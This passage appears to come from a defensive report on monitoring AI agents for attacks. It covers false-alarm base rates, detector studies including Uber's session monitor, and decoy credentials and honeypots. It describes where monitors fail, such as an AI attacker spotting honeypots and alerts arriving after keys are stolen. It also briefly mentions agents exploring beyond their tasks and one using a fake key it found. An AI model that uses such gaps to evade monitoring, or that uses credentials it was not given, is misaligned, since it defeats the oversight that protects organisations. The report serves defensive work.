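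Agents also explore for legitimate reasons. A coding agent usually lists a project's files before changing anything, and Willison's harmless exploration of ChatGPT's container would look much like an intruder's. Because hostile sessions are so rare, even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 90% of hostile sessions and 2% of normal ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 normal sessions. Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts are real, or about 1 in 23. In general, if h is the share of hostile sessions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

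(h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

The table shows how that share varies with the detector. In the last two rows, the detector also requires a second suspicious sign, which appears in 80% of the hostile sessions that showed the first.

| Detector | Hostile sessions flagged | Normal sessions flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 2% | 1 in 23 |
| Misses nothing | 100% | 2% | 1 in 21 |
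| Far fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | About 1 in 2 |
| Two signs, unrelated in normal work | 72% | 0.04% | About 2 in 3 |
| Two signs that often occur together in normal work | 72% | 1% | 1 in 15 |

Cutting false alarms greatly improves the odds that an alert is a real attack, while catching the last 10% of attacks barely changes them. This weakens Akamai's case for runtime filters that flag probing questions, because far more customers than attackers ask a shop's assistant what it can do, and their questions could trigger false alarms.

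### Measured false alarms

Real detectors can do much worse than 2%. Chen and colleagues tested several on 55 attacks and 60 normal runs of an agent. Falco, an open-source tool that applies rules to system activity, caught 43 of the attacks but flagged 21 of the normal runs. At those rates, if 1 session in 1,000 were hostile, about 1 alert in 450 would be real. STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system), caught every attack but flagged 58 of the 60 normal runs. The attacks involved tampering with the agent's own files, so the rates for reconnaissance could differ. But both kinds of attack are hard to detect because they involve actions that agents also take in normal work.

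Bühler and colleagues also used Falco, with their own rules, which raised no false alarms in 32 runs. The rules flagged actions that few tasks require: reading credentials, changing files outside the workspace, running programs from untrusted places, gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts unrelated to the task. They did not flag general exploration of the environment. The rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out. The four misses were all the same attack, which changed a setting inside the permitted workspace and did nothing visible afterwards.

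A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would also make no errors in 32 runs about half the time, so this result doesn't prove that the rules would work at scale. But it suggests that what a detector looks for matters more than which tool is used. In a separate part of the study, Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had succeeded every time. In five, the agent had explored its environment in ways unrelated to the task. An alert for unnecessary exploration would have flagged those harmless agents.

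Looking at sequences of actions lets defenders treat exploration as evidence of an attack but not proof. Google Cloud has separate alerts for searches for private keys, passwords and cloud credentials. An agent that inspects its file systems, searches for keys and then contacts an unfamiliar server is much more suspicious than one that only inspects its file systems. But by the time the agent contacts the server, the keys may already be stolen. A defender could automatically cut the agent's network access when it searches for keys, and leave a person to decide whether this is an attack.

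Context can further improve detection. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber ran on employees' computers for more than ten months, and that eventually processed over 10,000 agent sessions a day. It collects the user's request and the agent's reasoning and tool calls, so it can compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. A language model quickly checks each session and dismisses those that are clearly harmless. A second, slower model examines the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy.

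On the team's own benchmark, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. In daily use, analysts judged 49% of its alerts false. Many of these came from complex but legitimate sessions, such as work on large codebases. Another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from Uber's own security testers. The remaining 34% flagged real problems, a far better rate than 1 in 23, but the most common problem was employees exposing credentials, often by accident, so the share of alerts that revealed an intruder was lower than 34%.

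Li and colleagues also found that credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared. The monitoring program collected data once an hour, too slowly to stop an intruder like the visitor to the AWS decoy. Uber then added a check that scans prompts for secrets before they reach the model. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real.

This kind of monitoring also creates new artifacts. Uber's system reads the same session records that thieves look for and keeps its copies for 13 months, much longer than Claude Code normally keeps the originals. Uber removes secrets where it can and allows only security staff to access the copies, but an intruder who reached them would still learn a great deal.

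### Decoys that no task needs

A decoy is a fake file, credential or service that no task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. Decoys are meant to avoid false alarms because normal work should never touch them, but an agent that searches a whole folder for a word may open every file there, including the decoy. An attempt to log in with a fake key is therefore better evidence than opening the file that contains it.

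Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for fake credentials. If there are m real ones and k decoys, and a thief who can't tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of catching the thief is

k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a stolen decoy. With one real key, four decoys and a 5% miss rate, the chance is 76%. It can fall to nothing if a settings file shows which key the agent actually uses. Malware such as Mini Shai-Hulud doesn't choose at all and takes every credential it finds. It would probably set off the alarm, but it would have the real key too.

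Chauhan and Revankar assume, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, that attackers may know the defender uses decoys but don't know which credentials are fake. Keeping that secret matters because decoys that look the same everywhere will stop working once attackers learn their telltale signs. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one AI attacker correctly identified open-source honeypots (decoy systems) in 97% of cases when its prompt described the signs and in 19% when it didn't.

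Where decoys are placed also matters. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set AI attackers against a mock service that held protected records and leaked a real key on a debugging page. In the first experiment, the decoys were elsewhere on the service. In both sessions, the attacker ignored them, used the leaked key and exported the records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model, 20 in each of three setups. With the leak in place, the model stole the records in all 20 sessions. It stole them in none of the 20 sessions without the leak, and in none of the 20 where a fake key replaced the real one. In 19 of the fake-key sessions, the model used the key and the system cut it off. Removing the leak prevented the thefts, and the fake key served to identify the attacker. The models were small, the task instructions specified where to look, and with only 20 sessions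 the true theft rate after the repair could still be as high as 16%.

In another test, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. A human employee would be much less likely to do that. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiments.

Decoys appear more effective in other studies. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker running Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of the ten trials with each of three decoy arrangements. Because the attacker rarely succeeded even without decoys, the more informative result is that it spent about 90% of its commands on decoys. That model is now old, and a stronger one might waste less effort on them.

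*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) described a defence that moves attackers away from the real target. A language model planned decoys for each web application from its source code. Once a visitor's behaviour confirmed an attack, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In experiments with an attacker called ARTEX, every confirmed break-in was to a copy rather than a real application. The decoys prevented break-ins to the real applications by triggering this redirection, so the defence depends on recognising the attacker before the first successful exploit.

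Decoys can also be documents. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes files with hidden marks that a model provider can recognise. If malware sends one to the provider's model to judge whether it is worth stealing, the provider can raise the alarm during reconnaissance, before the malware encrypts or steals anything. The method requires the provider's cooperation and would not work against an attacker who runs a model privately. It would also have missed the search in the Nx attack if the agents returned only file paths, because the mark is in the document's contents.

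Defenders can also use decoys to test an add-on before installing it. *SkillSentry* (2026) examined a package whose cleanup program was described as asking before it deleted files. The testers put decoy files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without giving permission. The program deleted files anyway, and did so again in a repeat test. With the package switched off, the decoys stayed untouched. The testers called the package malicious because it deleted files without asking, contrary to its description. They did not treat contact with a decoy as proof by itself.
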